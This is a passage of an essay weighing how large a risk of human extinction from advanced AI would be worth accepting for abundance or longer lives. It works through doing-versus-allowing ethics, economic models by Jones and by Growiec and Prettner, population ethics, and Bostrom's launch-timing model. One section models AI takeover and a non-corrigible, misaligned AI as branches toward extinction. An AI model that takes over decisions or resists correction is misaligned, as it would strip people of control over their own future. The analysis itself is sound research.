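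One way to break the tie is to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Most of us think it is worse to run over a stranger than to fail to rescue one. If AI killed everyone, the developers would have caused those deaths, whereas people die of old age whether or not anyone builds AI. On this view, the young person can refuse to let others endanger him. The old person has a claim to help, but not necessarily to help that endangers everybody else.

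A government that stops a willing company gets in the way of a rescue, whereas a company that drops its own project only fails to help. This difference counts against a ban, but less than it first appears to, because the government would be acting to protect third parties. The police may stop an ambulance that is about to drive through a crowd, but they would need a much better reason to stop the patient from taking a risky medicine that endangered only him. If AI's dangers could be confined to volunteers, the old person could take the gamble, and the young person would have no complaint.

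In Frick's vaccine case, all the children would die if nothing were done, and advocates of AI could defend the gamble by saying that ageing is like the virus. The comparison fits someone with a few months to live, but it fits the young person badly because he can expect another 60 years without any treatment. Slower and safer development may also be a counterpart to the first vaccine, which saved everyone, though not without harm.

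The kind of benefit also matters. Knutsson thinks we may drive a badly injured person to hospital a little faster, at some extra risk to pedestrians, but not merely to give somebody a more intense pleasure. He calls a benefit "pure" if it doesn't reduce anything bad, and finds it especially hard to justify risking great harm for a pure benefit. Curing diseases would not be a pure benefit, while making healthy people richer might come close. Knutsson doubts that positive value exists at all, but we can accept his contrast without sharing that doubt. The contrast suggests that the case for exposing people to risk is stronger for a medical breakthrough than for abundance in general.

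We can estimate how much the distinction between doing and allowing would have to matter. Suppose a loss that we cause counts m times as much as an equal loss that we fail to prevent. We should then accept the gamble if (1 − p)(a − 1) is greater than m × p, so the break-even risk is

p* = (a − 1)/(a − 1 + m).

| Weight on losses we cause (m) | Break-even risk if a = 2 | Break-even risk if a = 10 | Break-even risk if a = 35 |
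|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 97% |
| 10 | 9% | 47% | 77% |
| 100 | 1% | 8% | 25% |

If abundance would make life twice as good, we could refuse a 1% risk of extinction only by giving the losses we cause more than 99 times the weight of those we allow. Some people think killing is that much worse than letting die, at least when the victim has nothing to gain, but this is harder to believe when everyone at risk also stands to benefit. The distinction between causing and allowing losses can therefore lower the acceptable risk a great deal, but it rules out every risk only if we treat the prohibition on causing death as absolute, which would also require us to give up driving.

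Consent can raise the acceptable risk again. People who have agreed to the gamble can't complain that we imposed it on them, so it seems reasonable to give their losses a weight of 1. Suppose every adult in the world agreed, but children, who could not, kept a weight of 10. The average weight would be 3.7, and with a = 2 the break-even risk would rise from 9% to 21%. A contractualist who gave the same extra weight to losses we cause would still put the break-even risk at 9%, because each child's complaint would be as strong as before.

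## How much risk abundance is worth: the economic models

The values of a used so far, such as 2, 10 and 35, were mostly assumptions. Economists have tried to calculate a from how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer and how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death. In the best-known attempt, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a social planner who maximises everyone's expected utility, with death at 0, and asks how long she should let a dangerous but very productive AI run.

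### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simple model, each year of running the AI raises everyone's consumption by a proportion g and kills everyone with probability δ. Growth stops when the planner switches the AI off. Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, which keeps the algebra short.

The planner has to compare a small chance of losing every life with a percentage increase in consumption, so she needs the value of a year of life in units of consumption. Jones writes this as

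v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c),

where u(c) is the utility of living for a year with consumption c, and u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. US estimates value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Another year of AI costs δ × v(c) and brings in g. The planner should therefore continue until

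v(c) = g/δ.

With growth of 10% a year and a risk of 1% a year, she stops when the value of a year of life, v, has risen from six years of consumption today to ten. How much richer people must be by then depends on their relative risk aversion, γ. In the table, today's consumption is 1, and the constants 6, 7 and 6.5 are chosen so that v is 6 today.

| γ | Utility u(c) | Value of a year of life v(c) | Consumption when v reaches 10 | Years of AI | Total extinction risk |
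|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 + log c | 6 + log c | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, the planner stops after 40 years, when log consumption has risen by 4 and people are about 55 times richer. For comparison, US income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. At a 1% risk of extinction a year, the chance of surviving those 40 years is about 67%. With a γ of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years.

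If the annual risk is 2%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so she never switches the AI on, whatever her γ. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up", and under log utility, doubling one of them reduces the chance of extinction she accepts from one in three to zero.

These totals are lower than the break-even risks, because the planner stops when one more year would do more harm than good, and the whole venture is still worthwhile at that point. With log utility, making people 55 times richer raises their utility from 6 to 10, so *a* is 1.67 and the break-even risk is 40%. With a γ of 2, consumption rises by 57%, so *a* is only 1.06 and the break-even risk is about 6%.

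In this model, poorer people should accept more risk, because they gain more from each increase in consumption. For someone with half the average American's consumption and a γ of 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption. At an annual risk of 2%, that person would run the AI for more than five years and accept a total risk of about 10%, while the average American would refuse to run it. Someone with twice the average consumption would refuse even at 1%. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

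### Why infinite wealth adds so little

When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even infinite consumption therefore has an a of only 7/6, which gives a break-even risk of 1/7, or about 14%. When γ is 3, the upper limit is 6.5 and the break-even risk is 1/13, or about 8%. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and has no upper limit, so a planner would take any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption.

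Even the 14% is too high, because people would get richer without AI. Jones's second model takes this into account. The planner decides once whether to adopt the AI, and the whole extinction risk comes when she adopts it. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Mortality and the planner's 1% annual discount rate together reduce the weight on future utility by 2% a year.

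We can work out the case of γ = 2 by hand. A constant utility of 7, discounted at 2%, is worth 7/0.02 = 350. From this we subtract the discounted value of 1/c. With ordinary growth, 1/c shrinks by 2% a year, so its discounted value is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25. The status quo is therefore worth 325 and immediate infinite consumption 350. The break-even risk is

1 − 325/350 = 1/7 × 1/2 = 7.1%.

The factor of 1/7 is the gain if the economy would otherwise stand still. It is multiplied by 1/2 because, after discounting, ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway. With a γ of 3, ordinary growth would provide two-thirds of the gain, and the break-even risk is 1/13 × 1/3 = 2.6%. An AI that raised growth to 10% instead of infinity would justify a risk of 4.9% in the first case and 1.9% in the second.

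### Longer lives

The answer changes a lot if AI also improves medicine. Jones supposes that AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The third row below shows what his formula gives for a case he does not report, in which AI lengthens life but leaves growth at 2%.

| What success brings | Break-even risk if γ = 2 | Break-even risk if γ = 3 |
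|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Half the death rate, ordinary growth | 26% | 25% |
| Half the death rate, 10% growth | 29% | 26.5% |
| Half the death rate, infinite consumption | 30% | 27% |

Nearly all of the acceptable risk in the last two rows comes from longer life. Extinction takes away years of life and medicine adds them, so Jones says the two are "in the same units". Extra years can be as good as earlier ones, while extra wealth adds little for people who are already rich. Halving the death rate lowers the combined discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant level of utility worth a third more. That gives an a of 4/3 and a break-even risk of 25%. If the planner didn't discount later years, doubling life expectancy would give an a of 2 and a break-even risk of 50%.

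One assumption in the model lowers this figure and another raises it. The first is that the death rate is the same at every age, so everyone can expect to live another 100 years. If people had 40 years left on average and AI doubled that, longer life alone would justify a risk of about 36%. The second is that without AI, the economy would grow but medicine would not improve. If ordinary medical progress would lower the death rate to 0.75%, longer life from AI would justify a risk of only about 14%. The planner would also have to consider whether narrower medical AI could find these cures without the dangerous kind.

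The planner's total includes people not yet born. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality also makes the population grow faster. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) let AI change population growth directly and found that the acceptable risk rose linearly with population growth, until the planner would accept certain extinction. In the main example, the acceptable risk ranged from 8% to 52%, depending on how strongly the value of additional people diminished.

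### Growiec and Prettner's much lower limits

Growiec and Prettner describe the route to extinction as a series of branches. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the main decisions in society with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, they may still go wrong later, and with probability p₄ the AI is not "corrigible", meaning that nobody can correct its goals when this happens. The total risk is

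p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Someone who puts every branch at 50% gets a total of 19%.

They assume that growth can explode only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Abundance and extinction are then both possible only after an AI takeover. This matters less if utility is bounded. In Jones's model with a γ of 2, growth of 10% provides two-thirds of the benefit of infinite consumption, so a planner who could reach that rate while keeping humans in control would have little reason to give up control for the remaining third.

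Their planner compares 1.75% growth without a takeover to 5% to 40% growth after one. In their main example, growth after a takeover is 30% and the discount rate is 3%. With a γ of 0.7, the planner would accept any immediate risk short of certainty, and would even accept certain extinction after about 20 years. The table gives the results for higher values of γ. The second and fourth columns are not in the paper but are calculated from its formulas.

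| γ | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable immediate risk | The same risk if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% | 196 years |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ of 1.5, so their main result is a limit of 0.28%. (One passage of the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table and the discussion give 0.28%.) They also consider an AI that is safe at first but may cause extinction after 50 years because nobody can correct it. The planner would accept a 1.2% chance of that extinction. If the annual risk instead kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, she would never accept the AI.

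Growiec and Prettner differ from Jones mostly in where they put the zero of utility. Jones chooses it so that a year of life has the value Americans seem to give it. Growiec and Prettner put it at subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, as if someone could survive on about a dollar a year. With a γ of 1.5, present life already has more than 99% of the highest possible utility, so abundance can add almost nothing. At Jones's figure for US consumption, a year of life would be worth about $17 million, or nearly $2 billion with a γ of 2. People don't value safety that highly in practice. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption, as in Jones, the limit on acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner's main example rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

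They also leave out medical gains, replying that AI poses a far greater threat than the background extinction risks it might remove, such as asteroids or pandemics. But the gains in Jones's model come from curing diseases that kill individuals, and deaths from disease are much more common than extinction. If halving mortality lowered the discount rate in their main example from 3% to 2.5%, the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 17%.

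Their second question is how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI safe. With log utility and the same growth and discount rates, she would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because at 30% growth, people left with an eighth of their consumption would regain their original level within seven years. She would give up a quarter of consumption to remove a 1% immediate risk and a further 1% risk 50 years later.

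### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much Americans should pay to make it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that would be at least 5% of GDP a year. Neither figure includes the value of future generations. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

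Spending is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk, so he also models its effect. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, it comes after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75%. Optimal spending in this case is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. In ten million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, though it was zero in a third of them.

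These recommendations are inconsistent with the value of life they assume. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to measure income in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. If both are measured in single years, the same equation gives optimal spending of zero in the baseline case. With a risk of 5%, the lower of the two median answers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, it gives about 8% of GDP a year.

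So the case for large spending depends on the risk being higher than Jones's 1% or on more effective ways to reduce it. But in August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending a smaller amount, a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. Over ten years, this would cost each American about $2,800, which would be worth paying if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, though spending has certainly grown since.

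### How far to trust the inputs

The models give such different answers for a γ of 1 and a γ of 2 that we would need to know γ quite accurately. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates of γ from 92 studies of how people spread their consumption over time. The published estimates are too high on average, because journals favour some results over others. Corrected for this bias, the mean estimate is 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. The evidence is therefore consistent with both unbounded and bounded utility.

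Another test of γ is how the value people put on their lives changes with income. Kaplow (2005), in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, points out that this value should rise steeply if γ is high. In Jones's model, someone 10% richer should value her life about 12% more if γ is 1 and 23% more if it is 2. But Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The value of a statistical life*, reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries and estimated an increase of only 5% or 6%. This suggests a lower γ, which would lead a planner to take more risks.

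Both kinds of evidence come from people with ordinary incomes, so they don't show whether utility levels off at 50 times today's consumption, which is what matters for abundance. Jones prefers a γ above 1 partly because he finds it unappealing that a planner with log utility would risk almost certain extinction for infinite consumption. That is a reasonable reaction, but it means the model's results partly reflect a prior judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

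Economists estimate the value of life from small risks. If workers want an extra $1,000 to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they are said to value a life at $10 million. That doesn't mean any of them could pay $10 million to avoid certain death. With a γ of 2, Jones's average American would give up 5.7% of her consumption to avoid a 1% risk of death, close to the 6% we get by simple multiplication. To avoid a 50% risk, she would give up 75%, while multiplication gives an impossible 300%. The break-even risks above avoid this problem because they use small risks only to set the level of the utility function. But they still depend on the function's shape and on the assumption that the planner is neutral about risks to utility. If the planner gave a probability q the weight q² under Buchak's rule, the largest risk she would accept for infinite consumption would fall from 7.1% to 3.6%. For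 infinite consumption and half the death rate, it would fall from 30% to about 17%.

The shape of the function also gives implausible results for poor people. With a γ of 2, utility is zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and negative below that. Jones mentions that Americans live about 50 times better than people in the least developed countries. His formula gives those people a utility of −43, which would make their lives far worse than death, though they evidently don't see them that way. Growiec and Prettner avoid this by putting zero at subsistence, but then get absurdly high values for the lives of people who are better off. Neither version is a credible basis for deciding on behalf of the whole world, though Jones's is more believable for Americans.

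Like Harsanyi's sum, Jones's model treats people dying separately the same as everyone dying together, though Jones admits that many people would not. Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that if everyone dies together, no one is left to have more children.

A single planner's utility function also leaves out who gets the abundance, since these models assume everyone's consumption rises together. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) considers households that live mainly on their wages and can't buy shares in the private companies that own the AI. Such a household can lose from a development that raises total income. In that case, *a* is below 1 for the household, and it would veto the development even if there were no risk of extinction. If it could buy enough of those shares, it would gain and drop its objection.

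No one has to follow the planner's advice, either. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build AI as capable as humans. Once the market is large enough, the companies race even though reaching that goal has a negative expected value for them. A limit of 5% or 30% would not affect such a race unless somebody could enforce it.

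## People who would never be born

The planner in Jones's second model counts some people who are not yet born, but ex ante Pareto and Harsanyi's theorem apply only to a fixed list of people. That list can't include a child who would be born in 2150 only if humanity survives.

The difficulty remains even if humanity survives either way. Bostrom (2003) points out in *Astronomical Waste* that a choice that greatly affects the future also changes which sperm fertilise which eggs. Different people will therefore be born if we accept the gamble than if we decline it, and hardly any of them could say that we had made them better or worse off. Pareto comparisons are thus possible only for people already alive, who may be a tiny minority of those whose lives are at stake. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years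 with a steady population and lifespans of a century.

Everyone alive today will die even if humanity doesn't. The difference, as Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, seems to be that others will survive them, and philosophers disagree about why that matters. Let F stand for whatever extinction would destroy beyond the remaining lives of people alive now, on a scale where those remaining lives are worth 1 under the status quo. If humanity keeps F as long as it survives, with or without abundance, declining the gamble is worth 1 + F and accepting it is worth (1 − p)(a + F). The break-even risk is then

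p* = (a − 1)/(a + F).

| Further loss from extinction (F) | Break-even risk if a = 2 | Break-even risk if a = 10 | Break-even risk if a = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 97% |
| 1 | 33% | 82% | 94% |
| 10 | 8% | 45% | 76% |
| 100 | 1% | 8% | 25% |
| 62,500 | 0.0016% | 0.014% | 0.054% |

The last row uses Sagan's figure, which comes to 62,500 future people for each person now alive, and counts each future life as equal to a present person's remaining life.

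### Counting every possible life

For total utilitarians, creating a happy person improves the world just as making an existing person happier does, so F is enormous. Parfit illustrated this by comparing three outcomes, which were peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. With Sagan's figure, the first war is a loss of 0.99 on the scale above, and killing the last 1% adds a loss of 62,500.

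Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the first war would eventually restore the population. Alexandrie and Eden accept the ethics of his argument but dispute this assumption, according to *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, a summary of their chapter. If the first war permanently cut the population to a tenth of its former size, it would also destroy nine-tenths of F, and the step from peace to the first war would be nine times as bad as the step from the first war to the second.

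Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live in the future are much larger than Sagan's. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than 10¹³ potential lives. If people instead lived as simulations on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. Bostrom nevertheless concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than settling the stars quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is justified if it lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100 million.

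That reasoning applies to postponing abundance, not to giving it up forever. If later generations could have abundance only if we took the gamble now, success would also multiply F by a, and the break-even risk would return to 1 − 1/a, whatever the size of F. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy intelligent life from Earth or to curtail its potential drastically and permanently. On that definition, permanently refusing to develop advanced technology could itself be an existential catastrophe. A total utilitarian should therefore be extremely cautious about gambling now if the gamble can be postponed, but may accept a large risk if she is sure there will never be a better gamble.

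The main objection is that total utilitarians care about people only as containers for well-being. With an F of 62,500, they would have to accept the death of 99% of people alive today to lower the risk of extinction by two-thousandths of a percentage point, if the population recovered. They could add a rule against killing, but they would still consider the deaths themselves a minor matter. They also face what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than billions of people with excellent lives.

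Even someone who accepts the theory may doubt the size of F. A summary of David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* explains that a high risk of extinction in every century makes the future less valuable, because humanity probably won't be there to enjoy most of it. With a 20% risk per century, humanity can expect to last about 500 more years. Lowering the immediate risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of about five years. Figures as large as ten million years are possible only if the danger is temporary.

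### Counting only people who exist

On a person-affecting view, the loss of future generations is not a loss to anyone, so F is zero and the break-even risk stays at 1 − 1/a. The view is often defined to also count future people who will exist whatever we choose, but an extinction gamble involves no such people, because extinction would prevent all of them from being born.

Finneron-Burns (2017) reaches a similar position from contractualism in *What's wrong with human extinction?*. She considers four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. A contractualist counts only the last two, because only those are complaints that some individual could make. Trauma would make F slightly larger than zero if people saw the end coming, but not if the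 gamble failed without warning.

Bostrom discussed person-affecting utilitarianism in 2003, long before he used it in a model of AI. If nobody alive would live to see humanity settle other stars, he reasoned, sudden extinction would make each of the six billion people then living lose about 40 years of life. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, and preventing it would be one important goal among several. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that medical advances would let some of them live long enough to see it. In that case they had an immense amount to gain, and a person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first.

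The view that only the interests of people alive today count has implausible implications when the future is bad. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, compares humanity ending peacefully around 2200 with an endless succession of generations whose lives are all miserable. Extinction seems clearly better, but on this view there is no reason to prefer it, because almost nobody alive today would be affected either way. One could instead count possible people whose lives would be bad while ignoring those whose lives would be good. But any long future will contain some bad lives, so extinction would then seem better than nearly every future we could hope for.

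In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek dispute the assumption that merely possible people can't be harmed by not existing and so have no claim to be brought into existence. Their view is hard to accept, since there would be nobody to hold the claim. Häggström objects more simply in *Full speed ahead!* that he is alive now and cares about future generations. If what matters is what present people want, and not just how long and how pleasantly they live, the calculation should include their concern for their descendants. That concern would probably produce a modest F, since few people care about a distant stranger as much as about themselves.

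### The value of humanity itself

Many people think extinction would be terrible but feel no duty to produce as many happy people as possible. Some philosophers explain this by arguing that humanity is valuable in itself. Frick compares it to a great work of art or a wonder of nature. He argues that valuing such things properly means wanting them to survive, and that we should want humanity to survive in a flourishing state. Samuel Scheffler also thinks that valuing something involves wanting it to last, and much of what we value, such as singing, friendship and jokes, would disappear with us. Kaczmarek and Beard suggest that we also owe something to the dead, because people in the past made sacrifices for their descendants that will have been worthwhile only if those descendants exist.

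These philosophers can accept a finite F that doesn't grow with the number of future people. If humanity's survival matters as much as the remaining lives of everyone now alive, F is 1, and with an a of 2 the break-even risk falls from 50% to 33%. F would have to be 98 to rule out a 1% risk. Postponing abundance by a few decades would only slightly reduce the value of humanity, so this view, like the total view, favours waiting if that makes the gamble safer.

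Fanciullo objects that there is no good answer to how much humanity's existence is worth apart from the welfare of the people in it. Suppose a future has 1,000 lives, each slightly bad (−1) or slightly good (+1), and humanity's existence adds 100. If every life is bad, extinction is better. But if 540 are bad and 460 are good, the lives add up to −80, and the extra 100 makes this future better than extinction even though it contains more bad than good. A defender could say that humanity has its extra value only when the lives are good on balance. Then replacing a single bad life with a good one could add the full 100, which seems arbitrary. Fanciullo concludes that only the welfare of future lives gives us reason to prevent extinction.

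The first answer seems less damaging than he thinks. Anyone who would give up some human welfare to preserve an ancient forest already accepts this kind of trade-off. The objection also concerns futures where life is barely worth living or worse, while the gamble's opponents mostly want to protect a future people would be glad to have.

### Whether extinction caused by AI would be bad

The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. If an AI killed everyone, almost all philosophers would agree that the process was dreadful. To separate their views, Torres imagines that an AI persuades everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. People who object only to suffering and early death should have no complaint. Total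 utilitarians would still consider it an enormous tragedy, and people who think the world would be better without humans would welcome it.

Torres mostly shares the first position but still sees strong reasons to prevent extinction. We can't properly imagine the deaths of eight billion people, and people who knew that everyone was about to die would lose the usual comfort of knowing that others will live on.

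People who would prefer a world without humans have a negative F. If F is −0.5 and a is 2, the break-even risk rises from 50% to 67%. But most of them, like the philosopher David Benatar, reject involuntary extinction, so they could not support a gamble that might kill people who haven't agreed to it. Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction, by contrast, depends on caution about the possibility of a miserable future.

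Torres also points out that people who want to avoid "human extinction" may mean different things by it. Bostrom has used "humanity" for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, while Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. If an AI of that kind killed us and took our place, humanity in this broad sense would survive. For a total utilitarian, the loss would then depend on how good the AI's future was. If it was worth as much as the future it replaced, only present lives would be lost, and the break-even risk would return to 50% for an a of 2. If it was worth 1% less, the break-even risk would be only 0.16% with an F of 62,500. A total utilitarian would therefore need to be very confident about the inner lives of machines before this possibility could reassure her.

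### When declining is also dangerous

So far F has been safe as long as we decline the gamble. But humanity may die out anyway, and Bostrom argues that an AI that shared our goals could help to prevent wars and counter engineered pandemics. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of long-term survival without AI and 95% if the gamble succeeds. If F is so large that we can ignore everything else, we should accept when

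(1 − p) × 0.95 > 0.80,

which means when p is below about 16%. Someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival should therefore take a 10% risk of immediate extinction, since it raises the overall chance of survival from 80% to 85.5%. If success would also make the surviving future twice as good, and nothing else could, the limit rises to 58%.

The answer depends heavily on the 80%. If other measures could raise it to 90%, the limit would fall to about 5%, and at 95% there would be no reason to take any risk. Natural risks are too small to account for the remaining 20% on any timescale that matters here. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01% a century. Nearly all of the danger must therefore come from technology, and some of it may come from AI that somebody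 else builds.

We may also be able to decline now and accept later. Suppose twenty years of research would lower p from 10% to 5%. If the risk of extinction from other causes during those years is 2%, waiting gives a survival chance of 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 88.4%, compared with 85.5% for going ahead at once. Going ahead at once would be better only if the risk from other causes during those years exceeded about 5%. On this view, the main drawback of delay is the chance of dying out while we wait, and settling the stars later hardly matters.

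Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more general reason not to wait too long. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on how advanced technology is. If technology stopped at a level with a risk of 0.2% a year, the total risk would be 18% after a century and 86% after a thousand years, and it would eventually approach certainty. If the dangerous period would instead last a century and lead to a safe one, moving through it twice as fast would lower the total risk from 18% to about 10%. They also argue that reaching safety need not depend on luck, because richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety.

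But this result assumes that every technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a case in which protective measures improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. They also distinguish the risk of living with a technology from the risk of developing it. If each new technology carries a fixed risk when people first try it, speeding up only brings that risk forward, while stopping avoids it. The extinction gamble is mostly a risk of development. Their argument therefore gives a reason to value what a safe AI could do about other threats, but it doesn't lower p.

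### A planner who cares more about the future

Jones tests how his limits change when the planner discounts the future less. The first two rows of the table are his results for an AI that brings infinite consumption. The third uses his formula for a case he does not report, in which people have fewer children as they live longer, so the population grows no faster than before.

| What success brings, besides infinite consumption | Ordinary discounting, γ = 2 | Less discounting, γ = 2 | Less discounting, γ = 3 |
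|---|---|---|---|
| No medical gain | 7.1% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Half the death rate, same birth rate | 30% | 91% | 91% |
| Half the death rate, fewer births to match | 7.1% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

If AI brings no medical gains, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero as the discount rate approaches zero. The reason is an economic version of Bostrom's argument about delay. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the upper limit of utility anyway, so AI would only get them there sooner, while extinction would deprive them of an endless future.

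The result reverses with medical gains. In Jones's example, births, deaths and the planner's impatience together reduce the weight on future utility by 0.55% a year without AI. Cutting the death rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers that reduction to 0.05% a year. A constant level of utility is then worth eleven times as much, so the planner would accept up to about a 91% chance of extinction (1 − 1/11). If the yearly reduction fell to zero, the future with AI would have infinite value and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

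This enormous gain comes from the size of the population. With a fixed birth rate, the population's annual growth rate would be half a percentage point higher forever, so after a thousand years there would be almost 150 times as many people as without AI. The third row shows that if births fell to match the lower death rate, the medical gain would add nothing. The model also assumes no background risk of extinction. With a 0.2% annual risk that AI could not remove, the 91% in the second row would fall to about 68% when γ is 2.

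Jones argues that the fixed birth rate is not essential, and offers another example without discounting. The same number of people are born each year, and AI doubles how long they live. The planner would accept a risk of up to 50%. But births are fixed here too, so the population doubles. If the world could support only as many people as before, births would have to halve, and the total number of years lived would stay the same. The planner would then accept no risk for longer lives, because she is indifferent between one life of 200 years and two equally happy lives of 100. People already alive would prefer the longer life, because they would live the extra century themselves.

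## When to launch, if existing people are all that counts

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that only the interests of people alive today count. On that assumption, Bostrom works out how much risk they should accept and how long they should wait for the risk to fall. He does not claim that the assumption is true. He leaves future generations for another paper, along with what he calls "arcane" questions, such as whether we live in a simulation.

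### Now or never

In the simplest model, superintelligence is launched either today or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If it is launched and people survive, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, so they live another 1,400 years on average. If p is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which gives the break-even risk of 97% mentioned earlier.

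More generally, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life. The break-even risk is

p* = 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

This is the familiar 1 − 1/a, where a is the gain in length of life multiplied by the gain in quality.

| Remaining life after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
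| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

So even 20 extra years would justify a one-in-three risk of killing everyone. The same arithmetic would also allow killing 97% of people so that the rest can live longer.

Bostrom adds that p is the probability of extinction, not the probability that the AI is misaligned (has goals that conflict with ours). A misaligned AI might leave some people alive, so he thinks the acceptable probability of misalignment could be as high as 100%. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, replied that survivors might end up in permanent servitude. If that would be worse than death, the acceptable risk is lower than the table shows.

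### What a year of waiting costs

The 97% figure applies only if the alternative is never to launch. In Bostrom's second model, people can launch later, and safety work lowers the launch risk by a fixed proportion each year. While they wait, people die at a rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, a year.

Suppose they are deciding whether to wait a little longer. Let r be the rate at which the launch risk falls (about 0.105 if it falls by 10% a year). Waiting a year lowers the risk by about r × p. It also costs a fraction m₀ of people their chance of a long life, though they would have survived an immediate launch only with probability 1 − p. Finally, people get to live the year itself whatever happens at the launch, which adds a small benefit of m₁. Waiting is worthwhile as long as r × p + m₁ is greater than m₀ × (1 − p), so they should launch once the risk has fallen to

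p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk falls by 10% a year, the option of waiting lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 19%. The delays below are from the paper, and the second column follows from the formula.

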